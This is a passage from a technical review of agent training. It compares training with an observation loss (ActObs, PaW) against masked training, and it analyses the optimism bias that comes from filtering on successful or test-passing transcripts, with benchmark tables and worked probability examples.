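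### Learning from observations on purpose

Two groups argued in 2026 that masking discards useful information. A transcript shows both what the agent did and what happened next, and a model that can predict the consequences of a command may choose better commands.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested this on terminal agents. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50,000 transcripts from a stronger model, in which terminal output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version only on the agent's tokens and another, called ActObs, on the terminal output as well, with equal weight for every token. Both versions then went through the same GRPO training on 2,392 tasks with pass-or-fail checks, with no loss on observations.

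The two versions performed similarly after the fine-tuning but differed after GRPO. The table gives the percentage chance of solving a task at least once in the stated number of attempts. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 terminal tasks, and aider-polyglot has 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages.

| Test | Attempts | 4B, agent's tokens only | 4B, ActObs | 8B, agent's tokens only | 8B, ActObs |
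|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 16 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| aider-polyglot | 1 | 9.7 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 14.2 |

The clearest gain is the 4.2 points on code editing with the smaller model. The standard errors for sixteen attempts are between 1.2 and 1.4 points, so the smaller model's lead of 1.1 could be due to chance, and the larger model's lead of 3.4 is a little under two standard errors of the difference. These errors come from resampling attempts at a fixed set of tasks and don't include variation between training runs. With the larger model, ActObs also did worse on a single attempt. Raising the weight on observations increased the chance of success within eight attempts but lowered the chance of success on a single attempt.

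Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the effects of fine-tuning. Training only on the agent's tokens made the model worse at predicting terminal output than before any fine-tuning, while ActObs preserved that ability. ActObs also led to a more varied policy at the end of GRPO, mainly in the later parts of commands, such as options and file paths. Raising the other model's sampling temperature until its randomness matched did not close the gap at sixteen attempts, and neither did adding a round of training on observations alone before the round on actions.

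Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, add the observation loss during reinforcement learning. Their method, PaW, trains the policy network to predict the observations in the attempts already collected for reinforcement learning. It uses only the turns where the agent was least sure of its action, on the view that these are the most informative. The policy loss still covers only the agent's tokens, and a later observation can't influence the probabilities of earlier actions, because the network reads from left to right.

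Added to GRPO, PaW raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played as text, and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 3 points on ALFWorld and 4 on WebShop. On question answering with search, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 0.9 points when PaW was added to GRPO and 3.0 when it was added to a different algorithm.

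These results don't conflict with the ablation in *Search-R1*. The unmasked runs there multiplied the log-probability of retrieved text by an advantage, so a bad outcome trained the model to assign lower probability to real search results. ActObs and PaW use an ordinary prediction loss, which never trains the model to make the tool's output less likely. They also leave observations out of the KL penalty. When Zhang and colleagues measured how far GRPO had moved each policy, they compared probabilities only at the agent's tokens.

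### All episodes or only the successes

What a model learns from an observation loss depends on which transcripts it sees. If the data include every episode, the best prediction is the true p(o|s,a). If the data include only successes, or we weight episodes by exp(r/β), the best prediction is the tilted distribution. For the gamble, the predicted chance of a win is 0.1 when the model trains on all episodes, 0.978 with exponential weights, and 1 when it trains on only the top-return episodes.

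Such a prediction could do harm even though the agent never writes observations, because agents often reason about what a command will probably do before they run it. A model that assigned the gamble a 0.978 chance of winning, and reasoned correctly from that estimate, would value it at 4.87 and choose it over a sure 1. The optimism bias would then re-enter through the model's predictions, even if the policy loss handled luck correctly.

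The selection does not bias predictions of an observation if it depends only on what came before that observation. Selecting turns where the agent was unsure of its action meets this condition, because that uncertainty comes before the tool's output. Selecting by outcome does not meet it, so ActObs needs a corpus that keeps the failures if its predictions are to match the real odds. PaW trains on the agent's own attempts, good and bad, but gives more weight to groups of attempts with a low average reward, which biases it slightly towards pessimism. For example, if a coin toss by the tool decides whether an attempt succeeds and each group has eight attempts, this weighting with a standard prediction loss would teach the model a 44% chance of success instead of 50%.

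PaW's actual loss for each token is 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and the method ignores tokens whose probability is already above a threshold. Lu and colleagues chose this loss so that the network would not waste effort on random details such as product names and identifiers. However, it doesn't train the model to predict correct probabilities. Without the threshold, if the chance of a win is one in ten, the model minimizes its loss by always predicting defeat. With the threshold, the prediction settles near the threshold whatever the true probability is. The model learns what usually follows a command, which may be all the policy needs, but its predictions are not reliable as probabilities.

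### Filtering on passed tests

The most common way to train agents on successes is rejection sampling fine-tuning. A strong model attempts many tasks, the trainer discards the attempts that fail, and a second model learns to imitate the rest. For coding agents, success usually means the final code passes a fixed set of tests.

In *Marathoner*, for example, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) built tasks from 100,000 changes to public code repositories. Each attempt ran in its own sandbox and got a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. They fine-tuned only on the attempts with a reward of 1, then continued with GRPO. The filter also helps exclude broken tasks, because a task that the strong model can solve is probably not broken.

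When the reward is pass or fail, exact imitation of the successes doesn't lower the success rate, by Russo's theorem. A repeatable sandbox also helps, because the same commands then give the same results and luck affects the outcome less. The pass-or-fail reward protects more reliably against optimism bias than the sandbox does.

Suppose that an agent can either guess the cause of a bug or investigate it. Guessing always gives the same result on a given task, but it works on only one task in ten, and the agent can't tell which ones. Investigating always works. If the agent starts by choosing each option half the time and the trainer keeps every successful attempt, the filtered data contain ten investigations for every correct guess, so the agent learns to investigate 91% of the time. Now suppose that a correct guess scores 1, an investigation 0.8 and a wrong guess 0, and that the trainer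 keeps only attempts that score above 0.9. Only correct guesses pass this filter, so the agent learns to guess every time and scores 0.1 on average, even though every sandbox was repeatable.

Even with pass-or-fail tests, wrong patches can get into the training data by luck. Suppose that a correct patch passes an unreliable test suite 95% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, and that the strong model writes both equally often. After one run, 76% of the patches that pass are correct. If the trainer runs the suite three times and keeps only patches that pass each time, 97% are correct, but this also discards 14% of the correct ones.

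Successful transcripts can also misrepresent the conditions the agent will meet. The sandboxes in *Marathoner* start without the packages a project needs, so the agent has to install them, and some tasks chain five smaller ones together. If each smaller task needed one download that failed 10% of the time, 41% of chains would include at least one failed download. If most of those chains then failed, the filtered data would contain few failed downloads and few examples of recovering from one.

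*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the filter matters in practice by comparing several choices of training data for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. The data came from 25,000 existing transcripts, 61% of which had failed, and the tests used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.0% |
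| 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed attempts | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| The same 10,000 attempts, with harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |

Training on failed attempts alone gave most of the improvement, so the filter's total effect, from selecting both skill and luck, was modest here. Most steps in a failed attempt are presumably sound, and the model learns from them how to use the tools.

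In the last row, another language model judged each step without being told whether the attempt had succeeded. Because this scores actions instead of outcomes, it could in principle also catch a mistake in an attempt that succeeded by luck. But when Slinko and colleagues also masked the steps it judged harmful in successful attempts, the result fell to 29.4%. The judge may not have been good enough. On steps that people had labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it called harmful were not harmful.

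### Measuring luck among the successes

None of the experiments above directly measures how many transcripts succeeded because of the environment. The nearest figure comes from Zhai and Wang, who ran a model eight times on each of 100 ALFWorld tasks. Every attempt failed in 25 tasks, every attempt succeeded in 14, and the results were mixed in 61. They collected this data to find out when a trainer can stop a group of attempts early. The mixed results don't show where the variation came from, because the model samples its words at random and could produce mixed results even in a completely repeatable environment.

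A trainer could separate the two sources by running the commands from each successful transcript again in a fresh sandbox and counting how often they still succeed. One win in ten would survive in the gamble, and all of them would with a deterministic tool. Replaying is only a rough test for long tasks, because an agent that saw a different error message would have typed a different command. Restarting the agent from a saved state just after an important decision, and letting it respond to whatever happens next, would estimate the average value of that decision, which the best policy depends on.
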